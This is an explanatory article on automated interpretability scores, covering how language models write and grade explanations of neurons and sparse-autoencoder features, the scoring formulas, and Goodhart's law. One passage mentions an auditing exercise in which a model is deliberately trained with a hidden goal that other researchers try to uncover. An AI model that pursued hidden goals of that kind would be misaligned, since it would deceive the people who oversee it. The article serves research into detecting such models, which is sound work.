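# Automated interpretability scores: grading neuron explanations with a model, and why optimising the grade can mislead

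## What is being graded, and what a good explanation is for

An automated interpretability score is a language model's numerical rating of a short description of the inputs that activate one small part of a neural network. The description is usually a phrase or a sentence, such as "days of the week". Researchers use these scores because a network has far more parts than people can check by hand. They use them to compare rival descriptions, and sometimes to compare whole methods of dividing a network into parts.

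### Neurons and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into lists of numbers that pass through a stack of layers. A neuron is one of the simplest components of a layer. For each token, it multiplies the numbers that reach it by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks, this function replaces negative values with zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation on that token. If a neuron's activation is high on "2001" and "2003" and zero on "pizza", a researcher might try "years" as a description.

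*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that yields one number per input. Neurons are units, and so are weighted combinations of neurons, which researchers call directions in activation space. In this field, an explanation is a short text describing which inputs activate a unit.

Many neurons are hard to explain because they respond to more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and no short phrase describes them well. The usual hypothesis is that they result from superposition, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes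 as a network representing more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because most concepts are absent from most texts, so the combinations seldom interfere with each other.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to pull the combinations apart. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and trained an autoencoder to rewrite its activations in terms of 4,096 components. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of the layer's 512 activations on some token, the autoencoder approximates it as

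$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction learned in training, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of component $i$ on this token, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes all but a few strengths to zero on any given token. Each component is called a feature, and its strength is called its activation.

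One of these features activates on Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The neuron that correlates best with it activates on a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who inspected only neurons would have missed the feature. The pattern also holds in Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model from 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 82% of a random sample of its features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

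### Too many units to read

Features are easier to describe than neurons, but there are many more of them, and even neurons are too numerous for people to explain by hand. In May 2023 OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a small model by later standards. A person who spent one minute on each neuron would need 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of forty-hour weeks. The research group EleutherAI used a figure of 1.5 million for GPT-2's features.

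One minute is also optimistic. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement, so one of them scored units by hand without knowing which were neurons and which were features. He used a rubric to rate how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the unit's activations and its effects on the model's output. To avoid judging a unit by its strongest examples alone, the team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 intervals and drew examples from across them. The work was so slow that he scored only 162 features and neurons. For anything larger, the team used Anthropic's language model, Claude.

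OpenAI had introduced the approach a few months earlier. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, then used that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. All the later work has the same three roles: the subject model, which contains the units to be explained; the explainer, which writes the explanations; and the grader, which makes the predictions or judgments that produce the score.

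### What researchers want from an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They attribute the need for it to incompleteness. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so nobody can test them all. People therefore ask for an explanation whose reasoning they can check.

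An explanation that no person understands is useless, however accurate it is. Explanations in plain language can still be ambiguous. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that even "years between 2000 and 2003" leaves open whether 2000 and 2003 count. OpenAI raised a harder problem, which is that some neurons may represent concepts people have no words for.

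An explanation should also hold on rare inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this coverage and warns that a minimal explanation may leave out variables that matter only on those inputs. Safety researchers often care most about rare inputs, because constant misbehaviour can be caught without special tools. Weak activations cause a similar problem. Bricken and colleagues note that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning when only their strongest examples are read. Even for their Arabic feature, which is more consistent than such neurons, Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens at high activation but only 25% where the feature is barely active.

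An explanation of when a unit activates can leave out what the unit does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help the model keep count of sentences. "Activates on full stops" is true in both cases, but a researcher who wants to change the model's behaviour needs to know which one holds. Huang and colleagues describe this as the difference between information that a network encodes and information that it uses.

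Finally, explanations should help people do something. Huang and colleagues mention safety assessments, bias detection and model editing. Auditing is a clear test case. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes an exercise in which one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who don't know the goal, try to find it. Sparse autoencoders have proved useful in that exercise. When an auditor searches thousands of explanations for something suspicious, a wrong explanation can send her to a harmless unit or hide the one she is looking for.

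These demands conflict, because a three-word phrase is easy to grasp but usually omits something, while a list of forty conditions may be complete without helping the reader understand the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the broad goal of understanding a model too vague to measure, so they use a narrower one, which is to give people an understandable approximation of the function from inputs to the unit's activation. Most work on scoring uses the same goal. It makes measurement possible but leaves out the unit's effects on the rest of the model.

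### From usefulness to a number

The most direct test of an explanation would be to give it to people with a real job to do and see whether they do the job better. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this application-grounded evaluation. For explanations of units it would mean running audits with and without them, many times over, with skilled auditors. Since almost nobody can afford that for each of 307,200 neurons, researchers make three substitutions:

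1. Human judgement replaces usefulness. People rate the explanation, or they use it in a simplified task. In one such task, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the output.
2. A model's success at predicting activations replaces human judgement. The grader takes the forward-simulation test in the person's place.
3. An estimate from a few sampled texts replaces the model's success across everything the subject model might read. By Huang and colleagues' account, OpenAI's score for a neuron came from ten texts, five containing its strongest activations and five drawn at random.

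Each step makes an assumption: that the explanations people like are the ones that help them, that the grader interprets an explanation roughly as a person would, and that ten texts can represent billions. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought evaluation without people was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the substitute.

Fixing one link does not fix the others. Suppose a grader, given the explanation "full stops", predicted a neuron's activations perfectly on a million texts. This would remove the sampling problem, but an auditor would still not know what the neuron contributes to the model's behaviour.

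Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders as measured by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. It later called this a significant tactical error, because nobody could tell from a better reconstruction figure what the autoencoders were good for. The team learned far more from concrete tasks. Reconstruction error is a different measure from an explanation score, but both are convenient measures that relate only indirectly to practical use.

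### Precision and recall

An explanation can go wrong by covering inputs that do not activate the unit, or by missing inputs that do. Two quantities keep these errors apart. For a given set of test inputs, let $E$ be those that fit the explanation and $A$ those that activate the unit. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Huang and colleagues read an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs the explanation describes. Precision measures the "all" part, which is the share of described inputs that activate the neuron, and recall measures the "only" part, which is the share of activating inputs that the explanation describes.

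Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the two with an imaginary neuron in an image model that activates on pets. The test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the first three.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 |

Both precision and recall are needed to detect explanations that are too broad or too narrow. If a neuron fires on pets, the explanation "animal" has the same recall as "pet" but lower precision, while "cat" has the same precision as "pet" but lower recall.

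The figures depend on the test set as well as on the explanation. If the set held the same three pets and 97 wild animals, the precision of "animal" would drop from 0.5 to 0.03, although neither the neuron nor the explanation had changed. They also depend on where one draws the line for "active". Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero. By that standard the explanation "Arabic script" has a recall of 0.81 for the Arabic feature, and with the line at an activation of 5 it rises to 0.98. (Bricken and colleagues call this quantity specificity, and they use sensitivity for what is here precision.)

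Somebody also has to decide which inputs fit the explanation. An explanation such as "years between 2000 and 2003" covers an unlimited number of strings, including "the year before 2002", so any test can use only a finite sample. Measuring precision requires inputs that fit the explanation, while measuring recall requires inputs that activate the unit, so a sample that works well for one may be nearly useless for the other.

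### Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to measure, and an explanation score is a proxy three steps removed from usefulness. Proxies have a weakness known as Goodhart's law. In its best-known version, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) repeats, a measure stops being a good one once people adopt it as their target. The law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later.

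Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, speak of a Goodhart effect when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four variants:

- Regressional: whoever selects the cases with the highest proxy values also selects for the noise that separates the proxy from the goal.
- Extremal: selection leads to extreme cases, where the relationship that held among ordinary cases no longer does.
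- Causal: someone intervenes to raise the proxy and thereby cuts its connection to the goal, like a teacher who improves the class's marks by altering them.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the story, possibly a legend, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones.

The regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it can be mild. Suppose a score is the sum of an explanation's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. An explanation that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average. A researcher who picks the top scorer therefore gets, on average, half the improvement that the score indicates. The effect is worse when large errors are more common than large differences in quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application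 to value alignment* (2024) analyses this same sum of goal and error and shows that, if the error has a heavy enough tail, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top values, so selecting harder beyond that point makes the outcome worse.

That theorem does not carry over directly to a score with a ceiling, such as a correlation, which cannot exceed 1. For such scores, the practical question is how many explanations near the ceiling are bad. The answer matters more the harder researchers try to optimise the score, and they have tried from the start. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI listed ways to raise scores: having GPT-4 revise its explanations in light of counterexamples, using a more capable explainer, or training the subject model with a different activation function. It also invited other researchers to develop techniques for "generating higher-scoring explanations".

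## Simulation scoring, step by step

The score that OpenAI invited others to raise comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which the company published on 9 May 2023. Nick Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and William Saunders devised the first version of the scoring. For each neuron, their method goes through four steps:

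1. Find texts on which the neuron activates strongly.
2. Show these texts to GPT-4 and have it write an explanation.
3. Give GPT-4 the explanation alone and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

GPT-4 is the grader in step 3. Researchers call it a simulator because it imitates the neuron, and they call the correlation in step 4 the simulation score.

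### Writing the explanation

The subject model, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the OpenAI team ran it on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token. One pass over these 3.84 million tokens gives the activations of all 307,200 neurons. The team then took the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) instead reports 50,000 texts, of which the team used the top 20. It adds that the team also tried showing the explainer random texts, which worked less well.

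Neurons differ in their activation ranges, so the team converted the activations to a common scale before showing them to GPT-4. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), they set negative values to zero, scaled the positive ones to a range from 0 to 10 and converted the results to integers. A 10 marks the neuron's strongest activation in the excerpts shown.

The prompt gives a few worked examples from other neurons, then lists the excerpts one token per line, each token followed by its integer. GPT-4 replies with a short explanation. This layout is hard to read, and Lee and colleagues found that it takes four times as many tokens as the text itself, with prompts averaging 2,338 tokens. They tried a simpler layout that shows the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most strongly activating tokens, which cut the average to 959.

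With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the simpler prompt raised the average simulation score of randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it made no significant difference (0.121 and 0.124). A low score can therefore come from an explainer that handles its prompt poorly, even when a short text could describe the neuron's pattern.

### Predicting the activations

The simulator receives the explanation and a text that the explainer has not seen. Its prompt gives the scale from 0 to 10 and adds that most activations will be 0. The text again has one token per line, but with the word "unknown" in place of each activation.

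GPT-4 does not have to write any numbers. At every position in its input, a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. At each "unknown", the team therefore looked up the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the integers 0 to 10 in that place. They ignored all other candidates, rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and took the average. If $q_k$ is the rescaled probability of the integer $k$, the predicted activation is

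$$p = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,q_k$$

If GPT-4 gives a probability of 0.6 to "0", 0.1 to "5" and 0.3 to "10", the prediction is $0 + 0.5 + 3 = 3.5$. A single pass through the model produces a prediction for every token. This only works if a number is a plausible output at each position, so the worked examples in the prompt begin with "unknown" entries and switch to real numbers partway through. A slower version of the simulator uses a separate prompt for each token.

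Averaging keeps information that a single best guess would lose. A token with a 40% chance of a 10 and a 60% chance of a 0 gets a prediction of 4, but its most likely value is 0, the same as for a token with no chance of activating the neuron. The average (the expected activation) also correlates with the true activation at least as well as any other prediction made from the same information.

GPT-4 processes text from left to right, so its prediction for a token depends only on the explanation and the text up to that token. GPT-2 XL has the same restriction, so its neurons cannot respond to later words and the simulator does not need to see them.

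### Computing the correlation

The last step compares two lists of numbers. Let $a_i$ be the true activation on token $i$ and $p_i$ the predicted one, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar p$. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between them:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

The sums run over all tokens of all test texts together. With this pooling, unlike with an average of per-text correlations, predicting which texts activate the neuron at all also raises the score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed the pooled correlation from GPT-4's stored predictions for 400 neurons and matched the published score every time.

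A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations. A score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship, and a negative score means the predictions tend to be high where the activations are low.

Suppose a neuron has the explanation "days of the week" and the text is "Shop shuts Monday and Wednesday", in which the subject model splits "Wednesday" into two tokens. The neuron activates strongly on "Monday" and more weakly on the second half of "Wednesday", where the word is complete. The explanation doesn't mention this delay, so the simulator predicts an activation on both halves.

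| Token | True $a$ | Predicted $p$ | $a-\bar a$ | $p-\bar p$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3.33 | 6.67 |
| shuts | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3.33 | 6.67 |
| Monday | 8 | 10 | 6 | 6.67 | 40 |
| and | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3.33 | 6.67 |
| Wed | 0 | 5 | −2 | 1.67 | −3.33 |
| nesday | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1.67 | 3.33 |

The average activation is 2 and the average prediction is 3.33. The products add up to 60. The squared differences add up to 56 for the activations and 83.33 for the predictions, so

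$$r = \frac{60}{\sqrt{56}\,\sqrt{83.33}} \approx 0.88$$

The false alarm on "Wed" is the only reason the score is below 1. Without it, the predictions would be 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 5, exactly 1.25 times the true activations, and the score would be 1 even though both positive predictions would be too high.

This holds in general. Suppose someone multiplies every prediction by a positive number $\alpha$ and adds a constant $\beta$. The average changes in the same way, so each difference from the average is simply $\alpha$ times as large as before:

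$$(\alpha p_i+\beta)-(\alpha\bar p+\beta)=\alpha\,(p_i-\bar p)$$

The numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of $\alpha$, so the score stays the same. The simulator can therefore use a scale from 0 to 10 without access to the neuron's real range. Bills and colleagues included a calibration step that converts predictions to the neuron's own units, but Chen notes that this leaves the score unchanged whenever the fitted line slopes upwards. The real units matter for other purposes, such as substituting predicted activations for true ones inside the model.

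The spacing between predictions does affect the score. Squaring the predictions to get 0, 0, 100, 0, 25, 25 would raise it from 0.88 to 0.93, because the false alarm would be smaller relative to the correct prediction on "Monday".

The example also shows which mistakes lower the score most. If the simulator had missed "Wednesday" and predicted only the 10 on "Monday", the score would again have been 0.88, the same as with the false alarm. If it had predicted the 5 on "nesday" and missed "Monday", the score would have been 0.29. Strong activations affect the score most because they lie furthest from the average. Since a false alarm and a missed weak activation can lower the score by the same amount, we can't tell from the score alone whether an explanation lacks precision or recall.

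### Choosing the test texts

Most neurons and features rarely activate, so a small sample of random texts often can't be used to score an explanation, even though such texts show how the neuron behaves on ordinary input. Suppose a unit activates on one token in 10,000, with activations scattered independently. Ten random texts of 64 tokens contain 640 tokens, and the chance that none of them activates the unit is $0.9999^{640}$, or about 94%. In that case all the true activations are zero, so the denominator of the correlation is zero and the correlation is undefined.

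In most of the remaining cases, the sample contains a single activation, and the score depends almost entirely on that token. If the simulator predicts only that activation, the score is 1. If it also predicts an equally strong activation on one wrong token, the score falls to about 0.71. If it predicts only the wrong one, the score is about 0. To get 20 activations on average, the test would need 200,000 tokens, or 3,125 texts. Scoring all the neurons in GPT-2 XL this way would require 960 million simulated texts, because each simulation covers only one neuron, whereas a single pass of the subject model gives every neuron's activations.

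Bills and colleagues mixed the five texts that activated each neuron most strongly with five random ones, a method called top-and-random sampling. The top texts ensure that there is some activation to predict. The random texts are there to test whether the simulator predicts little or no activation on ordinary text, where the neuron is mostly inactive.

Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers all its activations. The team still wanted to know whether the method would work if someone solved that problem. A neuron's strongest activations often share one meaning, so they can be used to partly test this.

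Both reasons are practical, but the resulting test looks very different from ordinary text. Five texts out of 60,000, or one in 12,000, make up half of the test. A top-and-random score therefore mostly measures how well an explanation separates a unit's strongest activations from unrelated text, and it tends to be high even for explanations that are too broad.

### The first results

Most of the 2023 explanations were poor by this measure, as OpenAI said in its announcement. The 400 neurons in Chen's sample have an average score of 0.160. Squaring the score, which is a correlation, gives the share of the variation in activations that the predictions account for when rescaled as well as possible. That share is under 3% for a score of 0.160 and 64% for a score of 0.8.

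OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI wrote that most of these high-scoring neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many interesting ones. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. EleutherAI later observed that a substantial portion of the sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2's early layers respond to particular tokens regardless of context. Such units are easy to explain, and their activations are easy to simulate from the explanation.

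OpenAI found that scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply with larger subject models. It suggested that the two trends might be connected, since larger models have more late layers, which may be harder to explain. Scores rose slowly with larger explainer models, but GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those people wrote.

A neuron can score low because it is polysemantic, because the explainer missed a simple rule that the neuron follows, or because the simulator misapplied a correct explanation. The score alone does not distinguish these causes. Lee and colleagues thought that the first two both contributed to the low scores. A better explainer can fix the second problem but not the first.

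OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation could fail badly on texts unlike those in the test, because it describes a correlation and not the mechanism that produces the activations. The team also had a test that accounts for a neuron's effects on the model's output by replacing true activations with predicted ones inside the subject model. That test needed more compute, so they used the correlation score as a substitute.

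### From scoring explanations to scoring methods

Researchers then used the score to evaluate sparse autoencoders. If neurons score badly because they are polysemantic, units with a single meaning should score better. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* tested this on small Pythia models a few months after the OpenAI release. It used a language model to explain and simulate 150 units of each kind, and compared the average top-and-random scores.

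The comparison covered five ways of dividing up a layer's activations:

- features from a sparse autoencoder;
- the layer's individual dimensions;
- random directions;
- principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most;
- independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent.

On average, the features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage over the alternatives.

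The individual scores give a better sense of what such an average contains. These are the first five features in one early layer, in the autoencoder's arbitrary order, so nobody picked them for their scores:

| Explanation by GPT-4 (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
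| the number "5", with weaker activation on personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The average score is about 0.31, roughly twice the average for Chen's GPT-2 XL neurons, but the subject models differ and the samples are too unequal for a fair comparison. The explanation about actions is so vague that a simulator could apply it to almost any verb, and the simulator's predictions were worse than making no predictions. The highest-scoring explanation, about the number 5, describes a feature with at least two meanings.

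Bills and colleagues used the score to test whether a given explanation fitted a given neuron. Researchers who average it over many units and compare the averages are instead asking whether one method produces more understandable units than another. The answer depends on the explainer and the simulator as well as on the units. The Pythia study noted that sparse autoencoders might work less well in the late layers, but that the explainer might also be the problem, because later features may be more complex and some are best explained by their effect on the output, which the explainer did not see. Models also sometimes failed to notice patterns that depend on the previous or next token.

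Despite this ambiguity, the method spread quickly. Bricken and colleagues used it at Anthropic in 2023 to compare their features with neurons, and Anthropic later used the same loop of explaining and simulating in its work on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Simulators since 2023

The original procedure needs the probabilities that the simulator assigns to each number, and companies do not always give outsiders access to them. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure later in 2023, they could not get these probabilities from GPT-4, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct instead.

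Their results show how much scores can change when the same neurons are scored again. One of their samples contained only neurons with published scores above 0.35. When they had GPT-4 explain these neurons afresh with the original prompt, the new scores averaged 0.228. The weaker simulator probably accounts for part of the drop. The regressional effect likely accounts for some of it too, since a sample chosen for high scores includes neurons whose first scores were high partly by chance.

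In 2024, EleutherAI instead had the simulator, the openly available model Llama-3 70B, write out its predictions in a fixed data format. Testing an explanation on five texts took about 24,000 tokens of input, 1,600 tokens of output and 74 seconds. At July 2024 prices, simulation for a million features would have cost $4,700 with GPT-4o mini or $96,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That was about 38 times the cost of asking the grader for yes-or-no verdicts.

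*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also has its simulator, Google's Gemini Flash, write a list of numbers between 0 and 10. This works with any chat model, but it replaces the weighted average with the number the model writes. The prompt allows decimals, so an intermediate number can still reflect uncertainty, provided the model is good at converting its uncertainty into a number.

The original approach is still possible with open models, where researchers can read the probabilities directly. Chen did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At first he collected the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but 21 of the first 100 texts failed because some position had no number among its top 20. Collecting the top 100 solved most of the problem. The full run of 11,590 texts took a little over two hours on one high-end graphics processor, or less than a second per text.

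Chen also tested several simulators on the same explanations and texts, using his 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The Llama model averaged 0.125 and GPT-4's published predictions averaged 0.160, but the difference was not statistically clear. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, averaged 0.197. Its lead over GPT-4 was statistically clear but disappeared when Chen scored the predictions on the order of the activations instead of their size (0.074 for Jev and 0.083 for GPT-4). He did not test any of the strongest models of 2026.

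The explanations in this test never changed, so the differences in score come entirely from the simulators. A score of 0.2 in one study may therefore be no better than 0.125 in another. Oikarinen and colleagues describe an evaluation as a source of predictions combined with a formula for comparing those predictions with the activations. Two studies can use the same formula and still produce scores that are not comparable, because their predictions come from different sources.

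The predicted activations don't have to come from a language model. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) applied simulation to image models using SigLIP, a network that rates how well a piece of text matches an image. The explanation serves as the text, and the rating serves as the predicted activation. SigLIP's ratings are not on the same scale as the neuron's activations, but this doesn't matter because the correlation ignores scale. In the paper's tests, explanations from earlier methods mostly scored poorly. *LINE* (2026) still uses this procedure, with the validation images of two standard collections, ImageNet and Places365, as the test set.

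For language models, *NeuronScope* (2026) also scores its explanations of polysemantic neurons by the correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out texts. Other researchers have moved to simpler tests but kept similar names for the result. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report "auto-interpretability scores" of 72% to 80% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder on Pythia-160M. These scores give the share of texts for which a language model correctly predicted whether a feature would activate, without saying how strongly or on which token, so they are not correlations.

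## Scores from yes-or-no verdicts and from generated text

Grading becomes much cheaper if the grader answers yes or no about a text instead of predicting a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared the cost of simulation with that of two such scores, detection and fuzzing. The token counts are for testing one explanation on 100 texts, and the prices are for 100,000 features:

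| Score | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price with Llama 70B | Price with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, one pass per text | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one prompt per token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Researchers without access to the grader's probabilities cannot use the one-pass version. They have to send a separate prompt for each token, which costs about 30 times as much as yes-or-no verdicts.

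Simulation also seems to need a better grader. Llama and Claude gave similar detection and fuzzing scores to the same explanations, but Claude's simulation scores were higher on average. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the price of verdicts from Llama, roughly $600, with the price of simulation by Claude, roughly $31,500. Researchers can spend the savings on testing each explanation on more texts. OpenAI scored each neuron on ten texts, whereas Paulo and colleagues tested most of their explanations on 200.

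A yes-or-no verdict ignores how strongly a feature activates. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little, because a feature is inactive on nearly all tokens and most of the variation in its activations lies between zero and non-zero. How much it loses depends on the feature. Suppose a feature is active on a small share of tokens, where its activations have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. A predictor that knows exactly when the feature is active, and always guesses $\mu$ there and 0 elsewhere, accounts for a share of the variance of about

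$$\frac{1}{1+(s/\mu)^2}$$

This is 80% if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 50% if the two are equal. Features with many weak activations and a few very strong ones are closer to the second case, or have a standard deviation larger than the mean.

### Detection

In detection, the grader receives an explanation and five short texts in random order, with nothing marked. It returns a list of five digits, with 1 for each text it predicts will activate the feature and 0 for the others. Given the explanation "days of the week", it should return a 1 for "Shop shuts Monday and Wednesday" and a 0 for a text about frozen pizza. A 1 is correct if the feature was active on any token of the text. The grader does not have to identify that token, so Paulo and colleagues describe detection as more forgiving than simulation.

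EleutherAI, which developed the method, published a first version in July 2024. It used 50 activating texts for each feature, five from each tenth of the feature's range of activations, and 20 random texts on which the feature was inactive. A grader that answered yes every time would be right on 50 of the 70 texts, or 71%. The group therefore reported balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of text equal weight:

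$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct yes}}{\text{activating texts}} + \frac{\text{correct no}}{\text{inactive texts}}\right)$$

A grader that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. The 2025 paper used 100 texts of each kind, so balanced accuracy is the same as the share of correct verdicts. On features from Google's Gemma 2 9B, the median detection score was 0.74 for explanations written for the feature and 0.51 for random explanations.

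The first fraction in the formula estimates the explanation's recall, provided the grader applies the explanation correctly. The second is the share of inactive texts that the grader rejects, which is different from precision. Random texts are so easy to reject that an explanation can be far too broad and still score well.

The activating texts come evenly from the whole range of activation strengths, so a text that barely activates the feature counts as much as one that activates it strongly. Simulation scores depend mostly on the strong activations. An explanation that fits only those can therefore have a high simulation score and a mediocre detection score, even if both graders apply it perfectly.

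EleutherAI's software, now called Delphi, is the current standard for labelling features, according to Parkhamchuk and Payne's *automating interpretability with agents 2*. The default run in Delphi's documentation records activations over 10 million tokens, generates explanations and scores them only by detection. It reports the numbers of correct and incorrect yes and no verdicts, along with the F1 score, a type of average that is high only when precision and recall are both high. Users can make the test harder by replacing the random inactive texts with ones similar in meaning to the activating texts.

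*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses another formula for detection, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A "detection score" of 0.8 can therefore be a balanced accuracy, an F1 score or an AUROC, which are not interchangeable.

### Fuzzing

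Fuzzing applies the same idea to tokens. The grader again gets an explanation and five texts, but some tokens in each text are marked with double angle brackets. For each text, it outputs 1 if every marked token fits the explanation and 0 if not. If the explanation is "days of the week", a text with "Monday" marked should get a 1, and the same text with "shuts" marked should get a 0. The name comes from software testing, where engineers feed programs random input to expose faults.

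How hard the test is depends on how researchers make the wrongly marked texts. In 2024 EleutherAI took texts that did activate the feature and marked randomly chosen inactive tokens in them, as many as an average text had active ones. The grader then had only the marks to go by, and the group found that it failed badly at spotting the wrong ones. In current pipelines, as Chen describes them, the wrong items are texts on which the feature is inactive, again with some tokens marked. That is easier, because a grader could reject many of these texts without looking at the marks. (Chen also found that the number and position of the marks can give away the answer.)

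A feature from Gemma 2 9B shows how fuzzing and detection scores can differ. According to its explanation, the feature responds to verbs that connect a subject with further details, typically in formal or descriptive writing. Its fuzzing score is 0.90, because the grader recognises a marked "is" as a fitting verb. Its detection score is 0.43, worse than guessing, because nearly every English text contains such a verb, so the explanation does not help the grader tell which texts activate the feature.

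The second feature responds to web addresses with query parameters, the part of an address that requests specific data. It scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the grader only had to tell marked links from other marked text. A simulator also had to predict which pieces of each address activate the feature, which the explanation doesn't specify.

### Embedding, surprisal and purity

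Two of the scores that Paulo and colleagues introduced need no verdicts. For the embedding score, a small model converts the explanation and each text into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A text's rating is the similarity between its list and the explanation's list, and the score is the AUROC of these ratings. Computing the embedding score takes about 4,000 input tokens per 100 texts, or $50 for 100,000 features. A model with 7 billion parameters did not give significantly better results than one with 400 million.

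The embedding score works best for features that respond to what a text is about. One Gemma feature activates on words such as "plus", and its explanation mentions logical operators and conjunctions. A simulator correctly predicted that the feature would activate on "plus", and the simulation score was 0.73, but the embedding score was 0.43 because one conjunction hardly changes the meaning of a sentence. Another feature, which the explainer described as words for movement or progression, had an embedding score of 0.74 and a simulation score of 0.04. Most of its activating texts mentioned motion, but the simulator predicted activation on the wrong words.

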